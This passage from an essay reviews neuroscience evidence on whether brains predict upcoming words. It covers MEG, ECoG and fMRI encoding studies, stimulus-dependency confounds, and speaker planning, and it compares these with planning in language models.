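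These results are good evidence against using a high brain score to argue that the brain predicts the next word. They are weaker evidence about prediction over several words, because a last layer specialised for the next token may be a poor place to look for information about later ones. Defenders of predictive coding can reply that the brain predicts ideas rather than words. Antonello and Huth find this plausible but too vague to test, and they don't regard their results as evidence against predictive coding itself.

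### Prediction in things that can't predict

The correlation between neighbouring words can make brain activity look predictive. When someone hears "New York", their brain responds to "New" before "York" begins. "New" often comes before "York", so a linear map can learn to predict the response to "New" from the vector for "York". The activity then seems to contain "York" in advance, even if the brain has only processed "New". Probes of language models have a similar problem in the other direction, since they can guess "York" from "New".

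In *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) tested how much this explanation can account for. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Three people had each listened to about ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. As in the ECoG study, a word's vector predicted brain activity before the word began, and predicted it better for words GPT-2 had predicted correctly.

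The researchers then replaced the brain recordings with fixed vectors for the words being spoken and with the sound of the speech, neither of which can make predictions. Both effects appeared again. The researchers could use a word's vector to predict the sound that came before the word, and this worked better when the word was predictable. They found the same with the podcast that Goldstein and colleagues had used.

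The usual corrections didn't solve the problem. Removing repeated word pairs left the effects in place. A stricter correction subtracts from each vector whatever a linear map can predict from the previous word's vector. After this correction, the vectors no longer predicted earlier vectors, but they still predicted earlier sounds. The corrected vector for "York" still identifies the word, so a regression can still learn which sounds usually come before it.

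The same objection seems to apply to the wrong guesses. GPT-2 computes its guess from the words just before it, so the guess is bound to be related to them. The guess's vector could match brain activity before the next word because that activity reflects the words the patients had just heard.

Many studies have found that reading times and brain responses depend on how predictable a word is, and Schönmann and colleagues don't deny that people predict language. They suggest two ways to find stronger evidence of brain activity for a word before it occurs. Researchers could show that brain recordings do better than the stimulus itself on the same test, which they didn't in the MEG data, or they could select words for which the earlier text and sound don't succeed on that test by themselves.

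A rise in brain activity before a word is even weaker evidence, because it doesn't identify which word, if any, the brain has predicted. Bernstein Network's *Language processing* (2026) describes a study that found such a rise in people listening naturally. The researchers interpret it as prediction.

### Adding future words to faster recordings

In *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2025) repeated both main analyses on the Sherlock Holmes recordings and the podcast ECoG data. They removed the influence of the eight previous words from each word's vector and still found a relation between the vector and brain activity before the word. They conclude that correlations between words can't explain this relation. That conclusion is doubtful because corrections of this kind failed for speech sounds.

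They next tested whether the brain represents a word in the same way before and after it begins. They trained an encoding model on activity 300 milliseconds after the start of a word, when the score was highest, and applied it to earlier activity. If the brain had activated the word's representation in advance, the model should have worked on that activity too. It worked for at most about 400 milliseconds before the word, much less than the total period in which separately trained models succeeded.

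Azizpour and colleagues then removed from the earlier activity anything they could predict linearly from the later activity. The 400-millisecond overlap disappeared, but the separately trained models still worked. This step removes shared activity whatever its source, so the disappearance isn't evidence against prediction. The success of the separately trained models shows that most of the signal before a word isn't an early version of the response to it.

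The brain might still predict a word using a different pattern of activity from the one it uses after hearing the word. Gwilliams, Marantz and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical dynamic coding coordinates speech comprehension in the human brain*, found that the pattern for each feature of speech changes over time. Similarly, the logit lens can fail when a model's layers represent the same thing differently. Azizpour and colleagues acknowledge that if a representation keeps changing, there is no stable pattern to activate in advance.

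They also repeated the forecast-score analysis. Adding the next word's vector improved the prediction of brain activity only from about 250 milliseconds after the current word began. The average gap between words was 230 to 240 milliseconds, so by then the listener was usually already hearing the next word. Adding words further ahead also helped only once the listener had heard them, but adding previous words improved the prediction from the start of the current word. These recordings therefore show the brain retaining earlier words, but give no sign that it predicts several words ahead.

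This counts against the idea that the brain activates specific words several places ahead. It doesn't fully refute the fMRI result, because the methods pick up different things. Azizpour and colleagues cite evidence that MEG mostly reflects the meanings of single words, while fMRI also reflects meanings that depend on several words together. They suggest that the forecast score may come from a general expectation about meaning.

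The disagreement continues. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, published in November 2025, still lists next-word prediction among the principles shared by brains and language models. In *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (2026), a commentary on Schönmann and colleagues' work, Antonello calls for experiments that test causes, since encoding models only measure correlations. Researchers can patch a language model's state and see what it writes next, but they have no comparable way to replace one person's expectation with another's.

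### How speakers use words they haven't said yet

Speakers have an advantage over listeners because they know roughly what they want to say. Upadhye and Futrell (2025), in *Back to the Future*, studied how later words affect the current one in conversation. One of their examples is "It's not against the law to send alligators through the mail". Many verbs could follow "the law to", but few fit with "alligators through the mail". If the speaker has already planned "through the mail", "send" should be easier to choose and say.

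Their measure is the information that the later words provide about the current word, beyond what the earlier words provide:

$$\log p(w_t \mid \text{earlier words},\, \text{later words}) - \log p(w_t \mid \text{earlier words})$$

Suppose "send" has a probability of 0.01 given only the earlier words, and 0.2 given the later words too. The measure is then $\ln 20$, or about 3. This measure resembles the conditional probe described earlier, which measures what a hidden state adds to a baseline. Upadhye and Futrell trained a small GPT-2 to estimate both probabilities with a single model. In its training conversations, they had moved one word of each utterance to the end, so the model learned to fill the gap.

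In 435,795 words of recorded conversation, speakers said words more quickly when the later words made them more predictable, even after accounting for word length, frequency, speaking rate and the earlier words. In slips of the tongue, speakers were more likely to replace the intended word with another if the wrong word fitted the earlier words, and less likely if it fitted the later ones. This suggests that the words speakers have planned help them avoid such mistakes.

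Like the forecast score, these analyses use the actual later words, so they don't measure a plan directly. The measure is also symmetrical, so it can't distinguish whether a planned phrase made "send" easier to say or saying "send" made the phrase easier to produce. Because the measure includes the whole rest of the sentence, it doesn't show how many words ahead people plan.

Recordings from speakers show planning more directly, though only a short way ahead. *Premotor cortex uses a compositional neural geometry to plan words* (2026) reports recordings from two people testing a speech implant. Before they attempted to speak, activity in a region that prepares movements encoded several upcoming speech sounds, enough to cover a whole word. When they were about to say more than one word, the activity mostly covered only the first. This activity prepares sounds, and people may choose words and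 meanings further ahead in other parts of the brain. *Spatiotemporal Dynamics in Prespeech Semantic Category Decoding* (2026) decodes the general category of a word's meaning before speech begins, but a category is much less specific than a planned word.

Morgan, Devinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding words during sentence production*, offer a method that could detect words further in advance. They trained classifiers to recognise six words from ECoG activity recorded while patients named single pictures, then used them to track the same words as the patients spoke in sentences. Since the pictures came one at a time, a classifier couldn't learn to identify a word from its usual neighbours. Detecting the last word of a sentence before the speaker had said the middle would therefore be strong evidence of planning. Having people complete rhyming couplets aloud would allow a fairly direct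 comparison with the planned rhymes in language models.

### Listeners, speakers and language models

A language model is like a listener while it reads a prompt, because someone else has chosen the later words and the model can only estimate them. Once it starts writing, its own outputs determine what comes next, as a speaker's do.

| | Listener | Speaker | Language model that is writing |
|---|---|---|---|
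| What determines the later words | Another person | The speaker's message and choices | The model's probabilities and the rule for picking tokens |
| Information beyond the words so far | The situation and general knowledge | Also the intended message | What the weights have learned |
| What a sign of a later word could mean | An expectation | A word already chosen | A likely candidate, or a near-certain choice |

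Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2026) scanned pairs of people during free conversation and found that speaking and listening rely on highly overlapping representations. In a language model the overlap is complete, because the model computes its hidden states from the tokens alone, so they are the same for a given text whether it wrote the text or read it. A speaker has a message before starting a sentence, but a model has no such separate message, so any plan has to come from the text so far.

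The difference between expecting a word and choosing it is also less clear in a model than in a person. A listener can find several words likely without settling on any, while a speaker may have settled on one before reaching it. A model's state can steer a line towards a later word, but the line can still end in another, as often happened with "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. This is more like a speaker with a few possible endings in mind than one who has already chosen. *What's the plan?* bases its idea of planning in language models on human speech planning, and the comparison works best for cases like this, where a likely later word changes the words before it.

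Human planning may also affect what language models learn. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) found that changes in a model's hidden states over about three words help predict how long people take to read, beyond the effect of surprisal. The paper suggests that about three words is also how far ahead people plan when they speak or write, and that models learn this pattern because their training text contains traces of it. On this view, a model's states could reflect the plans of the people who wrote its training text even if the model planned nothing. The evidence is indirect because the study measured reading, not planning.
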